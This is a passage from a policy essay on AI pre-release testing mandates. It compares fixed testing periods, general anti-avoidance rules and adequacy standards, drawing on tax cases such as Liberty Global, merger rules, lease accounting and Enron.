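If the developer supplied full computing power on days 19 and 20, only those two days would count. If it first supplied full power on day 21, the 20 qualifying days would run through day 40, and it could release the model on day 41.

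The developer might try declaring the early checkpoint final on day 1 and calling the next 18 days of training a series of changes. Paragraph 3 would then require the evaluators to confirm that the changes had not increased the risks. They could hardly do that without testing the finished model, and they would have to refuse if its dangerous abilities had grown.

The clause still allows some shortfall. A developer could supply exactly 90% of the planned computing power every day, which would give the evaluators the equivalent of about 18 full days. But the clause reduces the possible shortfall from 19 days to about two, since the bare rule would let the same developer provide only one day's work.

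A numerical minimum can reduce the number of judgments in the law, but this one still relies on two, both made by the evaluators. The first is how much to ask for in the test plan. The calculation relies on an honest plan, but an evaluator that wants access to the developer's next model may be reluctant to ask for much, and 90% of a plan that needs only a few chips is very little. The second judgment, under paragraph 3, is what has increased a risk.

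### Each new rule draws a new line

Critics of targeted rules can point to the history of the dividend deduction. After the 1984 reform, a company could qualify for the deduction by holding shares at its own risk for 46 days long before a dividend, then protecting itself against a price fall when the dividend came. In 1997 Congress changed the rule to count only days close to the dividend, and the *Internal Revenue Code* now requires the company to hold the shares for more than 45 days within a 91-day window.

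The law also had an exception for some "covered calls", in which a shareholder sells someone else the right to buy the shares. Congress narrowed the exception in 2004, as the current text on Tax Notes shows.

Even the phrase "substantially similar or related property" needed a separate regulation to define it, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reduction of holding periods in certain situations*. Under that regulation, a position in a broad basket of shares stops the holding period from running only if the basket overlaps with the company's own holdings by at least 70%, so a tax adviser can aim for an overlap of 69%.

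Article 14 has a similar loophole at its threshold. A builder could work at a site for exactly 12 months, and two sister companies could each add 30 days. The project would last about 14 months, but the sisters' time would not count toward the total because neither stayed for more than 30 days. Countries that sign the convention can also opt out of Article 14.

These examples show that companies can still get around targeted rules, but that tighter rules leave them less room to do so. Before Article 14, the same group could have split an 18-month project, or even a three-year one, among enough subsidiaries to stay below the limit. A company that wants the dividend deduction now has to bear some real risk for 46 days. A regulator doesn't need to close every gap if exploiting what remains isn't worth the legal fees.

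Slow repair of loopholes is a more serious problem for AI. Congress took 26 years to get from the first dividend rule to the second. A developer that released a model every 73 days, the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, would release about 130 models in that time. A testing law would have to let the regulator exclude new kinds of empty days without new legislation.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows something like this for its size and computing thresholds, but a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. By then, a developer on a 73-day cycle would have released two more models. The regulator could also raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train.

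A shorter notice period, such as 30 days, would close gaps faster. It would also remove some of the certainty that makes numerical minimums attractive to developers, since a launch plan that complied in March might no longer comply in April. For a rule about four weeks of testing, that uncertainty seems acceptable, provided the change doesn't apply to testing periods already under way.

### Urgent fixes and credit for early testing

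A strict freeze would leave a known fault in a released model unfixed for four weeks. Paragraph 6 of the model clause lets the developer fix it the same day and have the fix tested afterwards.

A developer could abuse this exception by presenting an upgrade as a safety fix, so it covers only changes that restrict what the model does. A new filter would qualify, but a round of fine-tuning that made the model both more obedient and better at writing code would not, even if the developer's main aim was safety. This is a drawback because fine-tuning is sometimes the best repair, but the developer could use a filter or withdraw the feature while evaluators tested the retrained model.

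Fixes need to be checked afterwards because they can fail. The UK AI Security Institute never got to check whether OpenAI's final repair of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. The institute had developed its attack in six hours, so five business days with a working version would probably have been enough to test the repair.

Before a model is released, paragraph 3 lets the developer repair a fault halfway through the testing period and still count the earlier days toward it, provided the evaluators confirm that the changes have not increased the risks. If confirming this takes three days, the repair may delay the launch by three days rather than four weeks.

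The clause as drafted does not count days of testing on early checkpoints. A legislator could allow up to 12 of the 20 days to be used to test earlier checkpoints, provided the evaluators had full access to them, and require the last eight to be used to test the release version. This split matches the earlier division of the work between preparing the tests and running them.

If the testers in the example had full computing power with the early checkpoint, 12 of their first 18 days would count. They would need eight more, from day 21 to day 28, and the developer could release on day 29 instead of day 41. The testers would have fewer days for open-ended work on the finished model. The credit still looks worthwhile because it gives developers a reason to involve outsiders during training. The right split will depend on how much preparation the tests need.

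### Who can afford the lawyers

Companies with many lawyers can look for ways around any definition, while companies with few may misapply it. Stricter thresholds can also burden companies that weren't trying to avoid the rules. Deloitte objected to a separate OECD proposal that would have created a taxable presence for some contractors in the extractive industries after 30 days. According to RegFollower, Deloitte argued that the rule would catch many businesses with minimal profits, some of them in one year but not the next. Deloitte advises oil and gas companies on tax, so it isn't neutral, but a low threshold would plausibly have that effect.

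The FRONTIER Act's rule on repeated training could cause a similar problem. The rule adds later training to the original run, so a small company that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning someone else's very large model might count as the developer of a frontier model. It would then have to publish a report before offering the model to customers.

A testing mandate could largely avoid this problem by applying only to large developers, since a group that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford legal advice. The bill limits its requirements for safety frameworks and annual audits in the same way.

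Most of the complexity also affects companies that want to do no more than the rules require. A company that buys shares and holds them unhedged throughout the 91-day window never needs to calculate a 70% overlap. Similarly, a developer that finishes its model, gives independent evaluators everything they ask for and changes nothing for 20 business days has little to dispute in the model clause.

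Among the large developers, though, the one with the best lawyers would still have an advantage. It would probably find the next loophole first, and its rivals would have to either use it too or launch later.

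## The case for a general anti-avoidance rule

If the law blocks only known loopholes, the developer with the best lawyers keeps its advantage. A general anti-avoidance rule could remove much of that advantage by denying companies the benefit of any arrangement they make mainly to defeat a law's purpose, whether or not the drafters foresaw it.

Tax authorities in the United States and Britain already have general anti-avoidance rules or doctrines, and American courts have used theirs against schemes that complied with every word of the tax code. But those cases often last about a decade, while a developer may replace its best model within three months.

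### Schemes that nobody foresaw

After a legislator writes a testing mandate, a developer's lawyers can study it for years. Even the model clause for a 20-day period has a gap. Suppose a developer gives evaluators the finished model, the documents and all the computing power their plan calls for, but only if they agree to spend the first ten days rerunning the developer's own old tests. Those ten days would count toward the 20 because the evaluators tested the model on each of them, even though they probably learned nothing new. A legislator could forbid that condition next year, but a regulator with a general anti-avoidance rule could refuse to count the ten days now.

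Congress accepted this argument when it wrote a general rule into the US tax code in 2010. A House committee reported at the time that rules alone can't efficiently determine the right result for every transaction someone might invent, so courts also need broader standards. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the report in April 2026 in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America*.

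Another argument for a general rule is economic: it makes searching for loopholes less profitable. Weisbach (2002), in *An Economic Analysis of Anti-Tax-Avoidance Doctrines*, makes this argument using the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage by which reported income falls when taxpayers keep 1% less of each extra dollar. Suppose the tax rate rises from 20% to 28%, so that taxpayers keep 72 cents of each extra dollar instead of 80, or 10% less. If they respond with tax shelters and reported income falls from $100 million to $95 million, the elasticity is 5% ÷ 10% = 0.5. If a strong doctrine makes most of the shelters useless, reported income might fall only to $98 million, and the elasticity would be 0.2. Weisbach argues that lowering the elasticity this way makes the tax system more efficient.

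He also points out that courts can't identify avoidance perfectly, so taxpayers respond to the doctrine by changing their behaviour in wasteful ways. A developer might likewise add an unwanted feature to an update just to have a commercial reason to give the regulator.

### The American tests

The American doctrine goes back to the US Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another business, and she wanted to sell those shares for herself. If her company had sold them and paid her the money, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, on 18 September 1928, she created a new company called Averill. Three days later her old company transferred the shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its stock to her. On 24 September she wound up Averill, received the shares and sold them at once.

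The tax code allowed shareholders to receive stock in a corporate reorganisation without paying tax on a dividend, and Gregory had followed its terms. The Supreme Court agreed that anyone may reduce their taxes by legal means, but it ruled against her because she had not done what the statute intended. Averill had done no business, and the Court called the whole plan "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

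A developer that hands over an early checkpoint only to start a testing period, and then discards the checkpoint, is using it much as Gregory used Averill.

Courts also developed the step-transaction doctrine, which lets them treat several formally separate steps as one. In a 1945 case, a company had negotiated to sell an asset and then passed it to its two shareholders, who sold it to the same buyer. The Supreme Court treated this as a sale by the company, which therefore owed the tax. Courts now use three tests for applying the doctrine, which can give different results. An AI regulator would also have to decide whether to treat separate steps as one if a developer planned from the start to turn version 5.0 into a much stronger model through five small updates.

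- Under the binding-commitment test, a court combines the updates only if the developer had already committed itself to the later ones when it released the first. It probably hadn't.
- Under the end-result test, a court combines them if they were always parts of a single plan. They were, so the developer loses.
- Under the interdependence test, a court considers whether the early updates would have been pointless without the later ones. Each was useful on its own, so the developer could win.

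A targeted rule that adds up all changes since the last full test reaches the same result as the second test, and nobody has to prove there was a plan.

Under section 7701(o) of the tax code, the general rule from 2010, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax and the taxpayer also has a substantial purpose for it apart from that tax. Some courts had previously accepted transactions that met only one of these conditions.

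If a transaction fails the economic substance test, the taxpayer owes the tax plus a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if the return did not adequately disclose the transaction. Preng, Webber and Vasquez (2026) explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* that good faith is generally no defence. Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that the Tax Court approved 40% penalties in May 2026. The lower rate for disclosure would be worth copying in a testing mandate, because it would give a developer with a doubtful case for calling its model an update a reason to tell the regulator.

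### When the general rule succeeded and the targeted one failed

The *Liberty Global* case is the best recent argument for a general rule. Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, found a gap in the tax law Congress passed in 2017. Over four days in December 2018, it carried out a four-step plan called Project Soy. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of artificial earnings in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, a Liberty Global company sold its interest in the subsidiary to the group's British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. The artificial earnings let Liberty Global treat the gain as a dividend and deduct all of it.

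The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a targeted, retroactive regulation in June 2019. A district court struck it down because the Treasury had issued it without asking for public comment. The same court then refused the deduction anyway under the general rule in section 7701(o), and the Tenth Circuit agreed in April 2026.

The case was easier than most because Liberty Global conceded that its first three steps had no meaningful economic effect and no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the economic substance doctrine was not "relevant" to those steps. The statute covers only transactions "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant" and does not define that phrase.

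Courts disagree about when the doctrine is relevant. The appeals court held that it is relevant when a taxpayer mechanically uses the tax code to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. Five months earlier, in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the US Tax Court had treated relevance as a separate question that judges must answer before applying the two-part test, by looking at how courts have used the doctrine. Because courts had often applied it to insurance, the Tax Court found it relevant to a Texas eye surgeon who was deducting payments to small insurance companies he had set up.

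A new testing law would have no past cases, so if a legislator copied the word "relevant" from the tax code, judges who followed *Patel* would have nothing to consult. It would be better to state in the law which duties the general rule protects, such as the testing period and the staffing floor.

### The British and OECD tests

Britain's general anti-abuse rule applies to arrangements that taxpayers entered into on or after 17 July 2013. An official applying it must decide whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. The official must also decide whether the arrangement was abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Relevant factors include whether the result fits the policy behind the law, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming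 in the text.

Lawyers call the second part the double reasonableness test. The taxpayer wins if a reasonable person could defend the arrangement, even if the official and most experts think it unreasonable. *SDLT avoidance* (Roberts, 2013) described the rule as narrowly focused, with several safeguards for taxpayers.

One safeguard is an advisory panel of tax professionals, which HMRC must consult before it uses the rule. HMRC's commissioners appoint the members, and HMRC's page *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* names six of them. The panel's opinions are not binding, but according to the Tax Journal, people are likely to take them seriously because of the members' skill and reputation.

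The principal purpose test in the OECD's multilateral tax convention is easier for officials to meet. A country can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude that getting the benefit was *one of* the principal purposes of an arrangement. The company then keeps the benefit only if it can show that granting it would fit the treaty's object and purpose.

### Merger waiting periods and digital platforms

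Two rules from outside tax law are closer to a testing mandate. Companies planning a large merger must usually notify the US government and wait 30 days before completing it. Like a testing period, the wait gives officials time to examine something before it becomes hard to reverse. Under a federal regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, officials disregard any transaction or "other device" that companies use for the purpose of avoiding this duty, and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

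Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016 shows the kind of conduct the regulation targets. Toshiba wanted the money, about $6 billion, before its financial year ended on 31 March. According to the US Justice Department, the companies placed the voting shares with a specially created company for a nominal sum, while Canon paid Toshiba the full price in return for an option to take over those shares later. Toshiba got its money without waiting for the merger review. The companies settled with the department in 2019, more than two years after Canon took ownership of the business.

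Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, contains two kinds of rule. The first forbids a company to split up its services in order to stay below the thresholds that bring it under the Act, so a regulator has to show a purpose. The second forbids a regulated platform to do anything that undermines effective compliance with its main duties, by contractual, commercial, technical or other means, so a regulator only has to show the effect. A testing mandate with a provision like the second could cover a developer that left its evaluators waiting eight days for a login, even if nobody could prove that the delay was deliberate.

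### A new model renamed two days before launch

Suppose a law requires 20 business days of testing for every new model but exempts minor updates. A developer has prepared a model for launch as version 6. It scores 12 points higher on a hacking test than version 5.2, which is already on sale. Two days before the launch, the developer renames the model version 5.3, declares it a minor update and skips the testing period. A manager has written in an email that the new name will save four weeks. Nothing else about the model, its price or its customers has changed.

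Under a version of the American test, a court would reason as follows:

1. The doctrine is relevant, at least on the Tenth Circuit's view, because the developer used an exemption for small changes to release a large one.
2. Apart from its effect on the testing duty, the renaming changed nothing.
3. The email shows no other substantial purpose.

If the developer failed either of the last two steps, the court would ignore the new name and the developer would owe 20 days of testing.

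A British official would first consider the developer's purpose. Given the email and the timing, it is reasonable to conclude that the developer mainly wanted to avoid the testing period. The official would then ask whether anyone could reasonably defend the renaming. The exemption exists because small changes bring little new risk, but a 12-point rise is not small, and renaming a finished model two days before launch is abnormal. Unless the regulator had previously accepted similar jumps as minor, the developer would lose here too.

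The two tests can give different answers when the motives are mixed:

| Why the developer chose the name 5.3 | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Only to skip the testing period | Fails | Fails |
| Partly to spare business customers the work of approving a new version | Might pass | Probably fails |
| Version 6 proved unstable, so engineers released a lightly fine-tuned 5.2 instead | Passes | Passes |

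In the second row, the name has a real commercial effect and purpose, which may satisfy both parts of the American test. Under the British rule, avoiding the testing period can still be one of the main purposes, and a 12-point rise is still hard to defend as minor. In the third row, the engineering reason led the developer to release a slightly modified old model, which is what the exemption was for.

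A change can also have a genuine engineering reason and still make the model more dangerous. Suppose engineers retrain version 5.2 to fix a fault in how it writes code, and this unexpectedly makes it 12 points better at hacking. They weren't trying to avoid testing, so a rule that depends on purpose doesn't apply, and the new version goes on sale untested. An honest motive can be a good reason to let a tax arrangement stand, but it doesn't make a model any safer. A general anti-avoidance rule could therefore only supplement a duty to test material changes.

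### How much general rules deter

Courts' decisions show that general rules can defeat particular schemes, but it is much harder to find out how many schemes they deter. In *The general anti-avoidance rule*, Cowx and Kerr (2020) examine whether corporate tax avoidance is different where a country has enacted a general rule. They call their study an initial investigation of a question that researchers had generally overlooked. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because a government that adopts a general rule may also be hiring more auditors and closing individual loopholes.

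How officials use a rule probably matters as much as its wording. Preng and colleagues report that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used section 7701(o) sparingly for years and began to raise it aggressively in a wider range of audits only in 2022. For the 12 years before that, American companies had much less reason to fear the rule, even though its text was the same.

In Britain, at least 80% of the 19 published panel opinions reviewed by Tax Adviser concerned contrived schemes for paying employees. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel opinion of 29 July 2026* (2026) still deals with such schemes. The rule may have deterred companies from trying more original schemes, or HMRC may refer only the cases it is sure to win. Either way, the opinions show that 13 years of a general rule haven't stopped people from selling one familiar type of scheme, so a testing regulator should not expect a general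 rule to deter every developer.

### Fair notice

Critics object that a company can't obey a rule if nobody can tell it in advance what the rule forbids. Judge Allison Eid made this argument in August 2026, when the Tenth Circuit refused to reconsider the *Liberty Global* case, with three of its 12 judges voting for a rehearing. In her dissent from the order in *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), she wrote that a test based on what Congress intended leaves too much to courts and the government. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026) describes briefs from the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups that also challenged the ruling. The law firm Davis Polk thinks the ruling gives the IRS "practical carte blanche" in that circuit. Davis Polk advises taxpayers, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the judges did leave the meaning of "relevant" very open.

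Eid proposed a narrower test in her earlier dissent. As Davis Polk summarises it, the doctrine would apply only when there is a dispute about whether the taxpayer has done what a provision requires in economic terms. Where the law offers a choice, such as when to sell a subsidiary, the taxpayer could choose whatever costs least.

That distinction would be useful in a testing mandate. A developer that opens a 20-day testing period in December, when many testers are away, is making a choice about timing that the law left to it. If a developer instead calls an untested model a minor update, it is claiming to meet a condition that it doesn't meet. Under Eid's approach, a general rule would apply to the second developer but probably not the first, although the first might waste more testing days.

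Uncertainty could also make models less safe. A developer unsure whether a repair counts as avoidance may wait for legal advice while the fault stays in a model that millions of people use. The general rule should therefore have the same exception for urgent restrictions as the model clause.

Advance clearance would help with notice, because a developer could describe its plan and the regulator would say whether it would challenge the plan. Taxpayers want this too. In HMRC's minutes *Personal Tax Offshore Anti-Avoidance Legislation*, officials report broad support for advance rulings on a different set of British anti-avoidance rules, along with requests for clearer definitions. But the IRS ordinarily declines to rule in advance on whether a transaction satisfies section 7701(o). A regulator may reasonably fear that companies will use clearances to learn exactly how far they can go, and it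 may also lack the staff to answer questions about every small update. Both problems would be smaller if clearance covered only the largest developers' few models and lapsed when the facts changed.

### Proving a purpose

In *Patel*, the government had unusually good evidence. The surgeon's assistant had emailed to ask for the maximum that the surgeon could pay into his own insurance company. His businesses paid just over $4.5 million in premiums over the years in dispute, while ordinary insurers charged them between about $68,000 and $106,000 a year for cover that he also kept. The US Tax Court also found that his lawyer had written a business plan to justify a decision already made.

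Few developers would leave such a trail. Davis Polk advises clients to preserve evidence from the time of a transaction that shows their business reasons for it. This sensible advice would help dishonest companies as much as honest ones. After the first ruling against a developer, lawyers would tell engineering teams to record a technical reason for each new version number.

Officials also lose when a company has real business reasons. In September 2025, a federal court in Michigan ruled for the drug maker Perrigo, which had assigned the supply and distribution of a generic heartburn drug to an Israeli affiliate. The court accepted that the assignment had economic substance and, according to Davis Polk, called the purpose requirement "not a demanding standard". Perrigo won an $89.2 million refund, according to EY's *District court judge approves final judgment in case on economic substance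 doctrine* (2026), and both sides have appealed. In Britain, HMRC lost *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Burlington Loan Management DAC* in the Upper Tribunal, where it had argued that a main purpose of a debt sale was to take advantage of a tax treaty.

Some anti-avoidance rules don't depend on motive. Roberts describes a British case that HMRC won under section 75A of the Finance Act 2003, a wide provision on property tax, regardless of what the taxpayer had intended. Under that section, officials compare the tax on a chain of transactions with the tax on a simple sale from the first owner to the last. A testing regulator could similarly ask how much testing the model would have had if the developer had launched it under its original name. In the version 5.3 example, the answer is 20 days instead of none. The email wouldn't matter, and the unexpectedly dangerous repair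 would need testing too.

### Cases that outlast the models

The most damaging objection for AI is that enforcement can be slow. In *Perrigo Company and Subsidiaries v. United States of America* (2025), the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan dealt with tax years that began in 2009. Law360's *Tax Court Nixes Trader's $170M Dividend Tax Break* reports that in August 2026 the Tax Court ruled against a trading firm under another anti-abuse rule, over deductions the firm had claimed for 2012.

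| Case | When the conduct took place | Latest ruling | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Global | December 2018 | August 2026 | Nearly 8 years |
| Patel | 2013 to 2016 | November 2025 | 9 to 13 years |
| Trading firm | 2012 | August 2026 | About 14 years |
| Perrigo | 2009 to 2012 | January 2026, now on appeal | 13 to 17 years |

A developer that released a model every 73 days would release about 38 models in the time the *Liberty Global* case has taken so far. By then, hardly anyone would still be using the first model, so a court order to test it for 20 days would protect almost nobody.

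Part of the delay comes from how tax works. Officials don't see a transaction until the company files a return, and any audit comes later. Money can also be repaid with interest after ten years, so nobody has to hurry. The British panel was meant to be quicker than the courts, but it didn't give its first opinion until 2017. The Tax Journal (2017) attributed the wait mostly to the timetable for returns and enquiries, and noted that almost all the court decisions HMRC received on avoidance that year concerned transactions more than ten years old.

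A testing regulator could avoid most of this if it learned of a doubtful arrangement before the launch. A law might require developers to give ten business days' notice of every update to a frontier model that they claim is minor, except for urgent restrictions. Three independent experts would get the developer's test scores and its reasons for calling the update minor on day 1, and give an opinion by day 5. If they thought the model was new, the regulator could start the 20-day testing period at once. The developer could still go to court, but the testing would continue in the meantime.

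This works because the remedy is small. The regulator only declines to count certain days, or to accept the word "update", and doesn't have to prove misconduct or impose a fine. The developer can fix this by doing the testing. *Liberty Global* was worth litigating for years because a deduction on $2.4 billion was at stake, but a developer that faces four more weeks of testing would often finish it before a judge could hear the case.

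A wrong decision that imposed four weeks of unnecessary testing would still cost the developer $200 million, assuming each week's lead is worth $50 million, as in the earlier example. Because no court could restore the developer's place in the market, there is good reason to use the British standard, at least for decisions that officials make in five days. Under that standard, the developer wins whenever someone could reasonably defend its position.

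The panel would also need members who understand frontier models but don't depend on the companies that build them, and there are few such people. When the European Commission published its Code of Practice in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to start recruiting from the industry's leading companies.

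### The interpretation recital in the European Code

The EU's Code already contains a weak form of the general rule in its ninth recital, under which signatories read the Code according to its purpose. The recital calls this especially important because AI is developing so quickly.

The AI Office could use the recital against a developer that split one large change into five small ones. It would argue that a series of changes can count as a "change" that materially undermines the case for safety, because otherwise the duty would not achieve its purpose. It would not have to prove that the developer intended to avoid the duty, which makes the recital easier to use than the American or British rule. Signatories also agree to read the chapter in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the AI Act, so the office could respond to a new avoidance scheme by publishing guidance, without renegotiating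 the Code.

But the recital only helps officials decide what words mean. The Code plainly allows some models released before its publication to serve as reference models. An official can't interpret the Code as forbidding this just because a developer chose an old model to reduce its testing. Under a true general rule, the official could accept that the developer had met the Code's conditions and still refuse the exemption. The recital also carries no penalty of its own, and companies that haven't signed the Code never agreed to it.

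Developers can also appeal to the purpose of the Code. According to its sixth recital, if a developer can show equal or better safety results by more efficient means, others should recognise this as an advance in the state of the art and consider adopting it. A company that finished testing in 12 days could cite that recital, and the AI Office would then have to judge whether 12 days of testing were as good as 20.

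## The case for judging adequacy instead of counting days and hours

If officials sometimes have to judge whether 12 days of testing were as good as 20, they could judge the quality of testing every time, and the law could drop the minimum number of days. The law could instead require developers to test each model adequately for its risks, and a regulator or independent reviewer would decide whether they had.

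The main argument for judging adequacy is that tests with the same number of days and staff can produce very different amounts of knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, while one tester of GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. No single minimum would have suited both. Developers also plan around the legal minimum, so if it is 20 days, they tend to schedule 20 days of testing, even for a model that needs 60.

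Under an adequacy standard, a developer gains nothing by giving testers an early checkpoint for 18 days, because the reviewer looks at what the testers learned about the released model.

### When a rule is worth the cost of writing it

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches. Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, so they pay for the research at the start. Officials and courts decide what a standard requires afterwards, which means paying for the analysis in every case, and companies also pay lawyers to predict the result. A rule is therefore better value when the same conduct happens often, as with speeding, and a standard is when cases are rare or differ a lot.

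Frontier AI is an awkward case. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every 73 days, as in the earlier examples, they would release 25 a year between them. Suppose the costs were as follows:

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | $10 million | $1 million |
| Applying it to one release | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |

The rule costs $9 million more to write than the standard but saves $0.5 million per release, so it pays for itself after 18 releases, or about nine months. It would be much cheaper than the standard if it stayed useful for two years, but more expensive if testing methods changed so fast that the regulator had to redo the research every six months.

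These costs are invented, and they leave out the cost of mistakes, which could exceed the table's total if a dangerous model got through. But they show that the small number of developers doesn't settle whether to judge adequacy or set a fixed minimum. That choice depends more on how quickly a good minimum goes out of date and how similar testing needs are from one model to the next.

### Leases that ran for 74% of a machine's life

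For more than 40 years, American accountants used fixed percentages to decide whether a lease was a debt. Under a 1976 standard, a company that leased a machine had to record a debt if the lease ran for at least 75% of the machine's useful life, or if the payments were worth at least 90% of its value. Two other tests covered leases that were really purchases. Any other lease counted as an "operating lease", much like ordinary rent, and the company mentioned its future payments only in the notes to its accounts.

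Suppose a company leases a machine that costs $10 million and lasts 120 months. If the lease runs 90 months and the payments are worth $9 million, the company records a $9 million debt on its balance sheet. If the lease runs 89 months and the payments are worth $8.9 million, it covers 74% of the machine's life and 89% of its cost, and the company records no debt.

A 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas found that firms that had relied heavily on debt-like leases moved sharply towards operating leases after the change. According to the magazine CFO, a trade association for leasing companies listed "balance-sheet management" second among ten benefits of leasing.

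In a staff report, the SEC (2005), which regulates American securities markets, described leases whose terms "approach, but do not cross, the 'bright lines'". The staff extrapolated from the filings of 200 companies and estimated that American companies owed about $1.25 trillion under operating leases that they couldn't cancel and didn't show on their balance sheets.

This story only partly supports adequacy standards, because companies also kept leases off their balance sheets under the international standard of the same period, IAS 17, which had no percentages. IAS 17 treated a lease as a debt if it ran for "the major part" of the asset's life. ICAS's *Sweeping lease accounting changes announced* cites an International Accounting Standards Board estimate that listed companies under both systems had about $3.3 trillion of lease commitments, with more than 85% off the balance sheet.

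Removing the reward for staying under the threshold did the most to solve the problem. IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 is now effective* (2019) explains that the new international standard ended the distinction for companies that lease assets, so almost every lease now appears as a debt. The American replacement, ASC 842, also puts most leases on the balance sheet, so an 89-month lease no longer keeps $8.9 million off it. ASC 842 still sorts leases into two classes, which affects how the expense appears, and companies may still use 75% and 90% to sort them.

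Some leases can still stay off the balance sheet. IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 Effects Analysis* (2016) confirms exemptions for leases of 12 months or less and for leases of cheap items such as laptops. Rent that varies with a shop's sales also stays off the balance sheet under both systems. A company can choose such terms to look less indebted, but it then gives up something of value, such as the certainty of having the building next year.

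A 20-day testing period that applies to "new models" but not to "updates" has the same kind of cliff as IAS 17, the old lease rule, because a developer that stays just under the line avoids all 20 days of testing. An adequacy standard could remove the cliff, but only if it required some assessment of every release, including "minor" updates. The assessment might take two days for a small update and 60 for a model with abilities nobody has tested before.

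### Enron and the 3% convention

Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, kept debts in separate companies it had set up for the purpose. Under the accounting practice of the time, a company could leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled it and had put at risk money equal to at least 3% of the entity's assets. The other 97% could be debt, even debt the company itself had guaranteed.

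The 3% figure came from a 1990 discussion of certain leasing deals. Accountants described it as the minimum acceptable investment, and SEC staff warned that some deals might need more. In practice, accountants came to treat 3% as sufficient, both for those deals and for many other kinds. The European Code gives 20 business days only as an example, but that number could also come to be treated as sufficient.

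In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out its partner in an investment fund called JEDI for $383 million without taking JEDI's debts onto its books, so it arranged for a new company, Chewco, to make the purchase. Chewco needed outside equity equal to 3% of the price, or about $11.5 million. Barclays supplied $11.4 million but demanded $6.6 million in cash as security. That left only about $4.8 million of the bank's money at risk, or 1.3% of the price.

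Chewco therefore failed the test. When Enron and its auditor acknowledged this in November 2001, Enron had to restate its accounts from 1997 onward to include Chewco and JEDI, which added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 alone. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

The episode shows a weakness of the fixed number, since a company that could hide hundreds of millions of dollars of debt behind $11.5 million of outside money had every reason to try. But a fixed number also makes violations easier to establish. Once investigators found the $6.6 million deposit, the equity was plainly too small, and nobody needed a long argument about whether Enron controlled Chewco.

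In 2003, American standard-setters replaced the convention with FIN 46, which based the decision mainly on who would bear most of the entity's losses or receive most of its gains. In 2009 they moved further towards judgment by requiring a company to include an entity in its accounts if it has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and a potentially significant share of the losses or benefits. Under this rule, a 3% investor who followed Enron's instructions would not have kept the entity off Enron's books.

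In 2005, SEC staff thought it was too early to know the full effects of the first change, but already found the guidance complex. Lawyers can also work around the judgment, because if two unrelated companies truly share power over an entity, so that every important decision needs the consent of both, neither has to include it.

### Experiments with finance chiefs

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) describes two experiments that tested whether managers behave better under a vague standard than under an exact one. Chief financial officers were asked to classify a lease. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to choose the treatment that made the company's accounts look better. They also agreed with one another more, contrary to what critics of vague standards would predict. A strong audit committee (the directors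 who oversee a company's accounts) restrained the officers who had the precise standard but made no difference to the others.

Agoglia and colleagues tested the explanation that an exact rule gives a manager an excuse. If the threshold is 75%, no regulator can object to a lease at 74%, but if the rule says "the major part", the manager has to worry about defending the choice.

Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, repeated the lease task with one change and got a much less reassuring result. Their 135 participants, 59 in the United States and 76 in Bangladesh, averaged 18 years of experience. Each played the controller of a company that would narrowly miss its profit forecast unless it kept a lease off the balance sheet. Half applied the 75% rule and half applied the "major part" wording. Some learned that the company's executives could sell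 their shares at any time, and others that the executives had to hold them for at least five years.

Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely keep the lease off the balance sheet) to 10 (definitely record it). Under the vague standard, the average fell from 6.9 when executives could sell at once to 5.1 when they had to wait. Under the 75% rule, it rose by 0.8, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants were therefore more inclined to record the lease under the vague standard than under the exact rule when incentives were short-term, as in the earlier experiments, but less inclined when incentives were long-term. Hunter and colleagues think participants serving long-term goals worried less about auditors and used the vague wording to keep a lasting debt off the balance sheet.

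They also asked what percentage "the major part" meant. Participants given the vague standard answered 63% on average, and only 26 of the 67 answered between 70% and 80%. "Adequate testing" would probably produce at least as much disagreement.

Hunter and colleagues describe two other studies that favour vague standards. Psaros and Trotman found that marginally more managers left an entity out of the accounts when they had a precise rule. Peytcheva showed people a picture that could be a duck or a rabbit and paid them more for calling it a rabbit. The type of standard made no difference when the picture was fairly clear, but when it was ambiguous, fewer people gave the higher-paying answer under the vague standard.

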